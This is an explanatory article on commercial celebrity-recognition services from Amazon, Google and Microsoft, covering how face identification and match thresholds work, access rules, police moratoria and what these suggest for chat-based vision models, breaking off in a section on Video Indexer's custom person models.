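# Commercial celebrity-recognition services and what they teach chat-based vision models

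## What is a celebrity-recognition service, and how does it put a name to a face?

A celebrity-recognition service is software that takes a photograph or video and returns the names of famous people whose faces appear in it. The customer's program sends the picture to a cloud provider, which compares each face with a list of famous people it has drawn up in advance and returns a name only if it finds a match. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all sold such a service as part of a larger product for analysing images and video.

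The service returns a short data record. Barr's *Amazon Rekognition Update*, the post that launched the feature at Amazon's cloud division AWS, shows a sample with the name "Jeff Bezos", an identifier, a match confidence of 97 and a field for web links. The record also includes the coordinates of a rectangle around the face. Google's version returned the name, the rectangle and the person's number in Google's own database of people and things, according to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*. Microsoft's *Face detection* describes the results in Video Indexer, a tool for searching footage. A user who selects a face sees the person's name, the percentage of the video in which the person appears and, for a celebrity, a biography.

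Celebrity-recognition services come with a ready-made list of people, unlike ordinary face search. AWS sells both. According to its *Celebrity recognition compared to face search*, the celebrity function can already recognise "well over a hundred thousand celebrities", while the general function lets customers search for anyone whose face they load. Customers cannot add people, such as a neighbour or an employee, to the celebrity function's list.

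### Detection, verification and identification

People use "facial recognition" for several different operations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that no universally accepted definition exists. Three terms keep the operations apart:

- **Face detection** establishes that a picture contains a face, and where. It gives no hint of whose face it is. A shop that counts visitors needs nothing more.
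- **Face verification** checks whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares the face in front of it with its owner's. The comparison is one-to-one.
- **Face identification** searches a set of known faces for the person in the picture. The comparison is one-to-many, and the searcher need not have any name in mind beforehand.

Celebrity recognition is face identification against a set that the seller supplies. The set is the *gallery*: stored faces, each with a name attached.

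### From pixels to a name

The software first detects the face, then turns it upright, crops it and shrinks it to a small square. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) gives typical sizes of 112 by 112 or 256 by 256 pixels, far below what a phone camera records. At that size, skin pores and single hairs disappear. A human examiner might tell identical twins apart by a mole, but the software typically doesn't use such marks.

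A neural network then turns the square into a *face vector*, a list of numbers that represents the face. Training on a very large number of photographs, each labelled with the person's identity, adjusts the network until photographs of the same person produce similar vectors and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones, whatever the lighting, pose, expression or age. The National Academies date the breakthrough to 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a network on between 800 and 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people. A trained network can also compute vectors for faces it was not trained on, so a provider with a gallery can add a newly famous person by storing a vector and a name.

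The software then compares two vectors by treating them as points in a space with many dimensions and measuring the distance or angle between them. One common measure is the cosine of the angle, a·b / (|a||b|) for vectors a and b, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The result is a similarity score, which is higher for more similar faces. In the simplest design, the software scores the new face against every gallery entry and sorts the results. Large systems take shortcuts. The National Academies mention one accurate algorithm that searches 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds.

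In the last step, the service compares the best score with the *match threshold*. If the score reaches the threshold, the service returns the name stored with that entry; otherwise, it returns no name. Hive, which sells such a service, states on its product page, *Celebrity Recognition Model*, that a face that belongs to no celebrity produces the words "No Match".

Google wrote of an indexed gallery and Hive writes of a curated search index, but Amazon's public description is less specific. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* state only that the service can identify celebrities whom its models "have been trained to recognize", which could describe either a separate gallery of vectors or a network with the names built in.

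The National Academies warn that similarity scores are not probabilities, because each developer uses its own scale (one runs from 0 to 1, another from 0 to 19,000) and no standard governs what a value means. A match confidence of 97 is therefore not a 97% chance that the name is right, though it looks like one. A low score can mean either a different person or the right person in a bad photograph.

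### Why "unknown" has to be a possible answer

When a system sorts a gallery of faces by similarity to a photograph, someone always comes out on top. This does little harm if the person photographed is certain to be in the gallery, because the system only has to find which face is theirs. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, call this closed-set identification and treat it as a special case. In the general case, open-set identification, the person may not be in the gallery, so the system must decide whether the face matches anyone there before it gives a name.

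Celebrity recognition is open-set, meaning that images can include people who are not in the service's database, such as film extras, sports crowds and passers-by in news reports. Microsoft put its list at around 1 million faces, which is large for the industry but still leaves out nearly everyone alive. According to the National Academies, the primary source of false matches is searches for people who are not in the database. Their example is a casino that checks patrons against a database of card sharps. Most patrons are not in it, so the casino should set its system to return only very similar candidates.

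A reporter for the Australian site Finder tried Amazon's demonstration on himself. He appeared regularly on Australian television but evidently was not on the service's list. The service matched him to a particular American journalist with 76% confidence, and it matched Finder's co-founder to Ryan Gosling.

An invented example shows what the threshold can and cannot do. The gallery holds an actor, a footballer and a singer, and a customer submits three photographs.

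| Photograph | Score: actor | Score: footballer | Score: singer | Result at threshold 0.60 | Result at threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor, studio portrait | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.22 | Actor (right) | Actor (right) |
| The actor, blurred and in profile | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.27 | Actor (right) | No name (a miss) |
| A stranger who resembles the footballer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.33 | Footballer (false match) | No name (right) |

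At the lower threshold, the service recognizes the actor in both photographs but gives the stranger a footballer's name. Raising the threshold leaves the stranger unnamed, but the service then misses the actor in the blurred photograph. No threshold gets all three right, because the stranger's best score (0.71) is higher than the blurred actor's (0.64). Better photographs or a better network could put the actor's score above the stranger's.

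Phillips and colleagues measure the two sides of this trade-off separately. The detection and identification rate is the share of photographs of gallery members for which the right person ranks first with a score at or above the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of photographs of outsiders for which the highest score in the gallery reaches the threshold. In the example, the lower threshold gives a detection and identification rate of 2 out of 2 and a false alarm rate of 1 out of 1, while the higher one gives 1 out of 2 and 0 out of 1. Each name that a provider adds to the gallery is another chance for an outsider's photograph to reach the threshold.

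The reliability of a returned name depends just as much on which pictures the customer submits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system correctly names 95% of listed people and puts a false name on 1% of everyone else. A film studio submits 10,000 faces, of which 8,000 belong to listed actors, and receives 7,600 right names and 20 wrong ones. A broadcaster submits 10,000 faces from shots of a football crowd, of which 200 belong to listed people, and receives 190 right names and 98 wrong ones. A third of the broadcaster's names are false, although the software and the threshold are the same. This is a technical reason, apart from privacy, for the advice in Google Cloud's documentation to use the feature only on professional media content in which recognisable celebrities are known to appear.

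A threshold that suits sharp portraits may not suit blurred ones. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on good police mugshots, then blurred or shrank the search photographs. As quality fell, the system recognised fewer than 2% of the people who were in the gallery but still rejected nearly all those who were not. It failed by returning no match, which in a media archive does less harm than returning the wrong name.

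Their alternative uses no threshold. Ten separately trained copies of a network search the gallery, and the person counts as known only if all ten rank the same identity first. When the person was in the gallery and all ten copies agreed, the identity was correct at least 97% of the time, even with the worst images. Lookalikes can still cause false matches, because with sharp photographs of people outside the gallery, all ten copies agreed on an identity in roughly 6 to 8% of cases. The test used only mugshots of Black men, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the method would perform on red-carpet portraits. Research of this kind is fairly scarce. According to *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), most academic work has studied the closed-set task.

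### What customers bought

Celebrity-recognition services were sold mainly as a way to make video searchable. Google product managers Barnes and Schwartz, in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (2019), called video "all but unsearchable" without expensive manual tagging, which requires somebody to watch the footage and write down who appears when. A recognition service produces a first draft of those notes. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Rekognition Video* (2017) promised time-stamped results that a media company could use to build a search index. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves the accuracy of celebrity recognition, adds new attributes* (2021) still promoted the feature mainly as a way to reduce repetitive tagging work.

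A sports broadcaster could use such an index to find every shot of a retired striker, and a picture agency could use it to sort decades of unlabelled photographs. The data can also serve viewers. AWS supplies a link to the celebrity's page on IMDb, the film and television database, where it has one, which is most of what a "who is this on screen?" feature needs. The technology news site 9to5Google suggested a streaming app that tailors itself to a viewer's favourite actors. The service is also cheap, with Hive charging $1.50 per thousand requests.

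These uses tolerate a fair number of errors. AWS says the purpose is to reduce a large body of images to a small set that probably contains a given celebrity, and it recommends that people review that set where accuracy matters. An archivist who finds the wrong person in the results loses a few seconds, and the misidentified person will most likely never learn of the mistake.

### From 2017 to 2025

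The three large providers began with similar technology and ended up with very different rules about who may use it.

- **June 2017.** Amazon added celebrity recognition to Rekognition, its image-analysis product, and AWS (2017) claimed coverage of "hundreds of thousands" of prominent people. Any AWS customer could use it. The video version followed in November.
- **October 2019.** Google introduced its own service, for media and entertainment companies that passed a manual review.
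- **June 2022.** Microsoft (2022) placed celebrity recognition under Limited Access, its rule that customers must register and win approval before they use a service. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to obtain approval, according to Microsoft's announcement.
- **September 2025.** Google shut its service down, a year after Google Cloud had given notice.

Google has since begun to retire the product that included the video half of the feature. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* sets September 2027 as the end date for the whole product and recommends that customers move to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. The recommendation covers video analysis in general, without guaranteeing celebrity recognition. Customers who follow it would move from a tool with a fixed set of functions to models that accept a picture together with a question in ordinary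 language.

Users now ask chat assistants built on such models who is in a photograph, the same question that celebrity-recognition services were built to answer. The older services answered it from a list that the provider had fixed in advance. Their customers held accounts and, at Google and later at Microsoft, had explained what they wanted the names for. An assistant has no such list, and its maker seldom knows why a user is asking. The photograph may show an actor at a premiere or a private person on a train. This leaves open which of the older services' choices about whom to list, when to return no name and which customers to admit can still guide a chat assistant.

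## How does Amazon's open service work, and what does it leave to the customer?

Amazon's RecognizeCelebrities function takes one picture at a time, sent over the internet by a customer's program. Amazon released it on 8 June 2017 in three of its data-centre regions (Virginia, Oregon and Ireland), and AWS invited customers in the launch notice to "simply log in" and try their own images. Amazon has since changed only details of the function and has kept the same rule on who may use it.

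### A request and its response

The request consists only of an image. According to AWS's *recognize_celebrities*, a reference page for programmers, the image must be a JPEG or PNG file. The customer either sends the file itself, up to 5 megabytes, or points to a copy in Amazon's storage service. The request has no field for a purpose or a match threshold, so Amazon decides how strong a match must be before it returns a name. Customers can discard weaker matches afterwards, but they can't get matches below Amazon's threshold. That threshold was evidently no higher than 76% when the Finder reporter tried the service, since he received somebody else's name at that confidence.

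The response sorts the faces into two lists. Each entry in the first list, CelebrityFaces, has the name, identifier, match confidence and links seen in the Jeff Bezos sample. It also contains:

- the celebrity's known gender (male, female, nonbinary or unlisted), which goes with the identifier and is not a guess from the photograph;
- a description of the face: its position as a fraction of the image's width and height, the coordinates of the eyes, nose and mouth, the angle of the head, the brightness and sharpness, whether the person is smiling and which emotion the face seems to show.

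The second list, UnrecognizedFaces, contains only a description of each face. AWS's *recognize-celebrities*, an older manual for the same function, works through an example picture, moviestars.jpg, using letters in place of the real names. The picture's five faces are listed here from left to right, with rounded figures.

| Face | Name returned | Match confidence | Sharpness | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
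| 1 | Celeb D | 97 | 83 | 61 |
| 2 | Celeb C | 100 | 87 | 80 |
| 3 | Celeb B | 97 | 83 | 79 |
| 4 | none | none | 94 | 79 |
| 5 | Celeb A | 100 | 79 | 42 |

The fourth face is the sharpest of the five, and the software reported more than 99.99% confidence that it was a face. (This score is separate from the match confidence, though a careless programmer could confuse the two.) Poor image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the missing name. The fourth person was most probably not on Amazon's list. The response doesn't include the closest candidate or that candidate's score, so a customer can't use it to guess who the person is.

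The current version also returns an apparent emotion for each unrecognised face, and whether the person appears to be smiling. AWS cautions that the emotion describes only the person's appearance, since someone making a sad face may not be sad.

According to the older manual, the service was limited to the 100 largest faces in an image and could name at most 15 of them. In the current documentation, both limits are 64. The response leaves out smaller faces, so it may not include a politician in the back rows of a stadium photograph whom Amazon could otherwise name.

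Amazon keeps no record of which images a celebrity appeared in, so a customer who wants a searchable archive has to store each result. The customer's program can then pass the stored identifier to a second function, GetCelebrityInfo, to look up the celebrity's name and links again. AWS may, however, store the images and videos that customers submit and use them to improve its products, unless the customer opts out.

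The video version works in two steps so that a program needn't wait while Amazon analyses a whole film. As AWS's *GetCelebrityRecognition* explains, the customer starts a job and receives a job number. Amazon posts a notice when the analysis is finished, and the program then fetches the results. A file can run to 6 hours or 10 gigabytes. The results give the time of each appearance, and the software can keep track of a celebrity whose face is hidden for part of a shot. Fast movement, blur and heavy make-up make it less reliable, and heavy make-up is common in the films that customers want to index. AWS's *Improved celebrity recognition is now available for Amazon Rekognition Video* (2021) names broadcasters and video-on-demand companies as the intended customers.

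### An account is enough

Anyone with an AWS account can use either version, not just those companies, and the sign-up process prompts people without an account to create one. Five days after the launch, a reporter at the technology site TNW (2017) tried the service on pictures of musicians. It recognised Mike Shinoda of the band Linkin Park even in fairly poor images of him when young. The reporter invited readers to try it too, noting that they would need an AWS account.

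AWS's documentation mentions a "permission" to run RecognizeCelebrities. The customer's own administrator grants it, to control which employees and programs can use the function. Amazon doesn't review who the customer is or what the names are for.

Some users get Amazon's celebrity detection through another company. Cloudinary, which handles images for websites and apps, offers it as an add-on that a developer switches on with a single setting. Even if Amazon did vet its own customers, it would have to rely on resellers like Cloudinary to vet theirs.

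According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, new customers have had no access to Rekognition's Streaming Video and Bulk Image Analysis since 30 April 2026, but accounts that had used them in the previous 12 months keep access. The change did not affect Rekognition's other features, and in early September 2026 AWS still listed RecognizeCelebrities and GetCelebrityInfo in its reference manual.

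### Guidance and contract terms in place of vetting

In its documentation and contracts, AWS advises human review where accuracy matters, tells customers not to use celebrity recognition in any way that could harm civil liberties, and states that the function is not meant for matching people who are not celebrities. In 2021, AWS added that customers should use the feature only where they expect to find a known celebrity in a "produced" image or video. That would allow a film still but not a frame from a street camera.

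Most of this is worded as advice, but it may be binding. In its service terms of May 2026, AWS requires customers to comply with the current technical documentation, including the developer guides, so a customer who ignored the sentence about civil liberties would arguably be in breach of contract. It would still be hard to say exactly where the breach began, because AWS doesn't define a harm to civil liberties or say who counts as a celebrity for this purpose.

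The contract also contains firmer rules, none of them written for celebrity recognition alone:

- In its Responsible AI Policy of January 2025, which covers all its AI services, AWS forbids customers to violate other people's privacy, including by unlawful tracking or identification. It requires human oversight of decisions that affect a person's rights, health or safety. Customers must also describe their intended uses if AWS asks.
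- AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms*, which apply to Rekognition and three other Amazon services, make the customer responsible for complying with laws on face data, such as those of Illinois, Texas and the European Union. Where the law requires notice or consent, the customer must arrange it on behalf of both itself and AWS. If someone sues AWS because the customer failed to do so, the customer bears the cost.

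Amazon's terms leave the customer to work out whether the law requires consent from the people in its images, and to pay if it gets the answer wrong. A bank that checks its clients' faces can give each of them a consent form, and Amazon's sample wording uses identity verification as its example of a purpose. But a picture agency with 40 years of street photographs has no practical way to reach the people in the background.

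The software doesn't enforce any of these rules. RecognizeCelebrities processes a film still and a photograph of a demonstration the same way, and Amazon generally learns about misuse only if someone complains. AWS promises to investigate reports of abuse, and Amazon told shareholders in 2022 that AWS would suspend or cut off customers who broke its terms. But a person whose name appears in a stranger's search results rarely knows there is anything to report.

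### Collections that customers build

Rekognition's celebrity function can name only people on Amazon's fixed list. With the same account, the customer can also use Rekognition's face search, in which Amazon's software looks for matches among people the customer has chosen.

The customer creates an empty *collection*, Amazon's word for a gallery that belongs to one customer, and submits photographs of the people to include. Rekognition stores a face vector for each face and then no longer needs the photograph. When the customer submits a new photograph, the service returns the stored faces that match, with the most similar first. The customer keeps the record of which name belongs to which face. Amazon describes uses such as letting employees into a building, and recommends a similarity threshold of 99% for public safety.

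Rekognition can search a collection of tens of millions of faces in real time on video. Storage costs one cent per 1,000 face vectors a month, so a million faces cost about $10 a month to keep. A customer can therefore make anyone searchable if they have that person's photograph and name.

A customer could also use the two functions together. RecognizeCelebrities gives the position of every face it could not name, and the customer could crop those faces and search for them in a collection. Amazon advises against using RecognizeCelebrities to match people who are not celebrities, but collection search exists for that purpose. Similarly, if a celebrity persuades Amazon to take them off its list, a customer who has loaded their face into a collection can still match it.

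The list still gives private people some protection, because Amazon does not supply their names. A customer who wants to identify them must first gather labelled photographs of them, which takes effort and in some places breaks the law. Someone who photographs a stranger on a train cannot get a name from RecognizeCelebrities or from an empty collection. Anyone who wants to use a fixed list in a chat assistant would have to check that no other feature of the assistant supplies the names that the list leaves out.

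### Police use and the moratorium

The public dispute over Rekognition concerned police searches for suspects, which rely on this second kind of function. In 2017 AWS promoted Rekognition to law enforcement agencies, using missing people as its main example. The campaign site Privacy SOS reported that by the summer of 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a coalition of 70 organisations, and groups of Amazon's shareholders and employees had asked the company to stop selling it to the police. The ACLU also ran a test in which Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, a result that Amazon disputed.

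Two years later, Amazon gave way and suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. It announced the decision in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* on 10 June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and two days after IBM announced its own withdrawal from facial recognition. Organisations that search for missing children and victims of trafficking could still use the service. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU (2021) responded that police use posed the same threats as it had a year earlier.

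The moratorium remains in force in the service terms of 11 May 2026, but it is narrower than the 2020 headline suggested. It covers the use of the "face comparison feature" by "police departments" in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms and found the wording about criminal investigations only from 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement. Amazon told the magazine that it had never relaxed the moratorium.

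It is unclear whether the moratorium covers investigators who don't work for a police department. The same service terms impose duties on "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. Staff who rely on the results need training, and the agency must tell the public how it uses the technology. Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm. These duties would have little point if the moratorium already ruled out every such use, so it probably doesn't cover all agencies.

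The FBI may be one of them. In January 2024, a government inventory showed that the bureau was using Rekognition in a scheme called Project Tyr to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, but the reply it printed did not make this clear. Rekognition also detects objects, so the inventory does not establish that the FBI uses the face functions.

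Celebrity recognition doesn't appear in the moratorium. A police officer who ran photographs of a protest through RecognizeCelebrities, to see which well-known people had attended, would clearly go against Amazon's civil-liberties guidance. The officer would also break the moratorium if "face comparison" includes a comparison with Amazon's own list, but the terms are unclear on this point.

Two lawsuits bear on whether customers have followed the rule. In Britain, a former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, alleges that the company sold Rekognition's face services to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's 2024 article *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis spent about 17 months in jail after police compared a blurry picture of a hooded, masked attacker with more than 250,000 mugshots and the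 search returned him as one of the candidates. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. In August 2026 he added AWS to his suit and named Rekognition as the software used in the search, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*.

If he is right about the software, the search took place during the moratorium, because the assault happened in December 2020 and he was arrested in August 2021. No court has yet decided whether the software was at fault, and much of the complaint concerns what the police did afterwards, including how an officer prompted the victim at a photo lineup. AWS replied that its terms prohibit police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, but that it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement and so doesn't know how the St. Louis police used the product. Customer privacy is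 a good reason for not looking, but it also means that Amazon can't readily tell whether customers obey its strictest rule.

### Amazon's case for open access

Amazon made its fullest argument for open access in 2018, in reply to critics. In *Amazon general manager of artificial intelligence highlights positive uses of Rekognition*, Wood (2018) wrote that the service gives developers new technology that is cheap and easy to use. He said they had used it to prevent human trafficking, reunite missing children with their families and make logins more secure. He added that other companies offered such services too. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon responds to call to stop marketing facial recognition to police*, Wood also wrote in the post that nobody had reported any abuse of Rekognition by law enforcement, and he cited Amazon's acceptable use policy as the safeguard.

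Amazon has since maintained that users must act responsibly and lawfully and that governments should write the rules for facial recognition. In its 2022 statement to shareholders, it described its own role as policy, contract terms, training and advice from outside experts.

This argument for open access has considerable merit for celebrity recognition. A small archive or a lone developer can use the service on the same terms as a film studio, without applying or waiting for approval. The service returns names from a list of famous people, and most mistakes end up in a catalogue where an editor can correct them. However, Amazon's examples mostly describe other functions. Finding a missing child, checking a login and searching for a police suspect all require comparison with photographs that the customer supplies. The strongest benefits and the worst harms in the Rekognition debate both come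 from face search and comparison, so open access is easier to defend for the celebrity function alone than for the whole product.

The point about reported abuse was weak even in 2018, since Amazon doesn't routinely see what customers do. Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Customer Due Diligence* (2024) argues that inadequate checks on customers endanger privacy and expose Amazon to legal and reputational risks. It also criticizes the company for not explaining how police use Rekognition outside criminal investigations. AWS already has a contractual right to ask any customer about its intended uses. It could ask before giving a new account access to the face functions, though that would give up the quick and equal access that Wood was defending.

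## What did Microsoft restrict in 2022, and what did it retire?

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to explain what they wanted facial recognition for and get approval before using it. The requirement covered face identification, face verification and celebrity recognition. Microsoft also announced that day that it was withdrawing features that inferred a person's emotion, gender, age and appearance from a picture of their face.

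In a July 2022 service notice, Microsoft listed face identification and verification under Limited Access, so customers could still use them if they registered and were approved. Some early coverage gave the wrong impression that Microsoft had retired face identification. In *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*, published on the Australian site InnovationAus, Brandon How wrote that the company was retiring its "identify and verify features".

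The changes affected three products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud: Face, which compares faces that the customer supplies; Computer Vision (now Azure Vision), which analyses images in general; and Video Indexer.

| Feature | New customers from 21 June 2022 | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and verification in Face | Approval needed | Free use until 30 June 2023, then approval needed |
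| Celebrity recognition in Computer Vision and Video Indexer | Approval needed | Same |
| Identification of the customer's own people in Video Indexer | Approval needed | Same |
| Inference of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup in Face | Not available | Available until 30 June 2023, then retired |
| Face detection, including head pose, glasses, blur and lighting | Open to all | Open to all |

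New free trial accounts on Video Indexer could not get the restricted features, and their owners had to move to a paid account before applying for them. Microsoft also retired Snapshot, which transferred biometric data from one Face subscription to another. Microsoft gave no separate reason in its notice, but customers could have used Snapshot to move face data from an approved account to an unapproved one.

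### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft said it made both changes to bring its products into line with version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page set of rules for its own product teams, which Microsoft (2022) published on the same day. The Standard is company policy and not law, so a person whose face ends up in a customer's system can't enforce it. According to Microsoft, a core group of more than 30 research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote this version. Microsoft had used an earlier version internally since 2019.

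The Standard has 17 goals. It breaks 14 of them down into numbered requirements and, for the other three, refers teams to Microsoft's separate rules on privacy, security and accessibility. It mentions facial recognition only once, in an example about image resolution, so nobody could have read the 2022 restrictions off the text. Instead, it lays down reviews that every product team has to carry out. These matter most for faces:

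- Before development starts, a team must assess how the system could affect people and society, and get its reviewers' approval. It must update the assessment at least once a year and whenever it adds a use.
- The team must check whether the system counts as a "Sensitive Use" or a "Restricted Use". Sensitive uses go to the company's Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements.
- The team must show that the system is "fit for purpose", meaning that it solves the problem it is sold to solve. If the evidence for a use fails, the team has to withdraw that use, close the gap or discontinue the system.
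- The system should work about equally well for different demographic groups. The team sets a maximum difference in advance and tells customers about any gap that remains.
- For services sold to outside customers, the team must publish a Transparency Note, a document that covers what the system can do, its limits, its intended uses and the evidence of its accuracy.

Two of these rules are weaker than they look, because the published Standard defines neither sensitive nor restricted uses. Microsoft also released a separate template with prompts for teams about sensitive uses, but it has not published its definition of a restricted use.

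Under the Standard's rule on demographic groups, a team can explain a remaining gap by "justifiable factors", such as image resolution in facial recognition. But Microsoft acknowledged in its announcement that poor image quality can affect particular groups unfairly. In work with Face customers, the company had found that some errors first attributed to unfairness came from dark or blurry pictures. It responded with a tool that flags bad lighting, blur or an awkward head angle before faces are compared. Only recording image quality as a justifiable factor would not help the affected group.

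The Standard also affected tools that don't identify people. Microsoft gave the Standard and Limited Access as its reasons for withdrawing a tool that blurs faces in video, in *Retirement of the Azure Media Redactor on September 14, 2023* (2022). These are odd reasons to withdraw a privacy tool, and by 2026 Microsoft again offered face blurring, through Face, without registration.

### Why emotion went and identification stayed

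Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave the reasons in a post on the company's blog. Microsoft (2022) borrowed its face recognition controls from Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice. A review had concluded that the voice software was useful in education and entertainment but could be used to deceive listeners. Microsoft therefore restricted who could buy it, defined acceptable uses in advance and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part. Face identification posed a similar problem, because it works well enough to be useful and the harm depends on who uses it and why.

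Microsoft doubted that its emotion-recognition feature could work for any customer. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what an emotion is, and that the link between a facial expression and a feeling may not hold across regions, demographic groups and uses. They also raised privacy concerns. Vetting customers would not have made the feature's readings more reliable.

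That argument doesn't apply to beards, because nobody disputes what facial hair is and a photograph usually shows whether someone has any. For gender, age, hair and the other attributes, Microsoft relied more on the danger of misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Fortune reported that companies had used such technology to monitor job applicants in interviews. But Microsoft also gave misuse as its reason for restricting identification, which it kept on sale, so the danger of misuse doesn't seem to justify a stricter rule for detecting makeup than for identifying people.

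Microsoft may have come to a similar view. Its May 2026 overview, *What is the Azure Face service?*, lists only emotion and gender as retired. Age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup are "limited", and a customer with a responsible use for them can write to the Face team. However, Microsoft's June 2026 change log still lists all seven attributes as retired. According to a third page, about Computer Vision, an older version of that product returns a gender and an age for every face it detects. These pages can't all be right, and a customer would have to try the services to find out which ones are. Amazon made no comparable change and still returns an apparent emotion.

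### The exception for Seeing AI

Microsoft kept the retired attributes for Seeing AI, its app that describes objects, scenes and people to blind users. The company said it would keep building them into such tools for "controlled accessibility scenarios". Outside developers lost a feature they could have put into any program, whereas Microsoft controls the whole of Seeing AI and knows roughly who uses it.

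This distinction makes sense if most of the harm comes from how the result is used afterwards. A blind user who learns that the woman across the table is smiling has learned what a sighted person would see, and no employer or insurer keeps a record of it. The distinction is less convincing for emotion. If expressions are a poor guide to feelings, the app will mislead a blind user as readily as it would an employer, though usually with less at stake. The exception also left rival makers of accessibility apps without features that Microsoft's own app kept.

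### How a customer gets approval

Microsoft offers Limited Access features only to "managed customers", which it defines as customers who work directly with one of its account teams. An applicant fills in a form, picks an intended use from a list and accepts the terms. Microsoft normally replies within 5 to 10 business days and rejects forms sent from personal email addresses. An organisation without an account team can still apply, and Microsoft will contact it if there is an opportunity to join an eligibility programme, but the company does not accept requests to become a managed customer. These rules probably exclude many small archives and individual developers, even those with harmless plans.

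Microsoft decides at its "sole discretion" who may use celebrity recognition in still images, and it may later ask customers to confirm their details again. It doesn't explain in its rules how it judges an applicant who has an account team and a listed use.

Much of the restriction comes from Microsoft's list of approved uses. Its 2026 Transparency Note for Face lists six commercial ones. Most concern people who deal directly with the customer, such as bank clients proving their identity, staff entering a building or blocked users trying to sign up again. The one that fits celebrity recognition is searching a media or entertainment archive for a face and producing searchable notes. Public bodies may do the same with public archives, for instance to identify historical figures in old footage, and may also search for missing people or respond to life-threatening emergencies. Microsoft's *Get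 face detection insights* includes the example of a sports agency looking for a particular footballer in its own footage. Neither list would allow a member of the public to identify a stranger.

Approval doesn't relieve the customer of its legal duties. Like AWS, Microsoft makes the customer responsible for telling people that their face data is being used and for getting their consent where the law requires it. A broadcaster with Microsoft's approval therefore has the same difficulty notifying people in the background of old footage, and getting any required consent, as one that only had to open an AWS account.

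Since April 2023, software vendors have been able to issue digital tokens that let their clients use restricted Face features without going through Microsoft's formal approval process. Microsoft therefore relies on the vendors to know their clients, much as Amazon relies on resellers such as Cloudinary. The announcement of this change does not mention celebrity recognition.

### The ban on US police use

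Microsoft's police ban is two years older than Limited Access. On 11 June 2020, a day after Amazon announced its moratorium, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. The ban was still in the 2026 documentation. It also prohibits other customers from using the technology on behalf of a US police department, and anyone setting up Face must first accept this condition.

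Microsoft's ban is broader than Amazon's moratorium. It covers more than criminal investigations, makes no exception for missing persons and applies to all facial recognition in Azure, with Video Indexer given as an example. It almost certainly includes celebrity recognition, since the still-image version uses Face to compute and compare face vectors. An American police officer who ran protest photographs through Microsoft's celebrity function would therefore break the rule, whereas Amazon's terms are unclear on this. Microsoft is hardly clearer than Amazon about federal agencies. One passage of the Transparency Note refers to "state or local police", which suggests that the ban does not cover the FBI.

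Police in other countries can apply, but only for a few uses. Microsoft permits identification to help prosecute or defend a suspect whom the police have already caught, if the person being identified is not a minor, a government authority has specifically approved it, and the courts are fair and independent. The St. Louis search in Christopher Gatlin's case would not qualify for this use in any country, because the police had a picture but no suspect. Microsoft also forbids police worldwide to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras.

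### Names inside general image analysis

Customers could get celebrity names from Computer Vision without sending a separate request for them. Microsoft's *Domain-specific content detection* describes two ways to use the celebrity model, either by itself or as an addition to an ordinary request to analyse a picture. In the second case, the software first classifies the picture using 86 broad categories. If it assigns the category "people", it also runs the celebrity model and adds any name it finds to the results.

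In Microsoft's sample response, the software classifies a photograph as showing people, with a score of 0.84. It then names Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, with a confidence above 0.99. A similar model for landmarks recognises the Forbidden City in Beijing, so the response shows both who is in the picture and where he was.

The customer has to turn on the celebrity model by listing it in the request's settings. But a program usually sends every picture with the same settings, so the service can name people in thousands of photographs without anyone having asked about a particular person.

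Captions bring the service closer to a chat assistant. According to the Transparency Note for image analysis, Microsoft uses the celebrity model to write more descriptive captions when a famous person is present. A customer who asked only for a description could therefore receive a name. Since Limited Access came in, only approved customers can get names this way. For everyone else, the same product can still describe the people in a picture, but it can't use the celebrity model to identify them. (Elsewhere the note claims that Azure Vision has no facial recognition at all, which contradicts its own account of the celebrity model.)

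### Custom person models

Customers can also train Video Indexer to name people who aren't famous. They build a *custom person model* by pairing a name with pictures of that person's face, as Microsoft's *Customize a person model in Azure AI Video Indexer* explains. When the software detects a face it can't match, it marks the face but leaves it unnamed. An editor can then type in a name, which adds the person to the account's default model.

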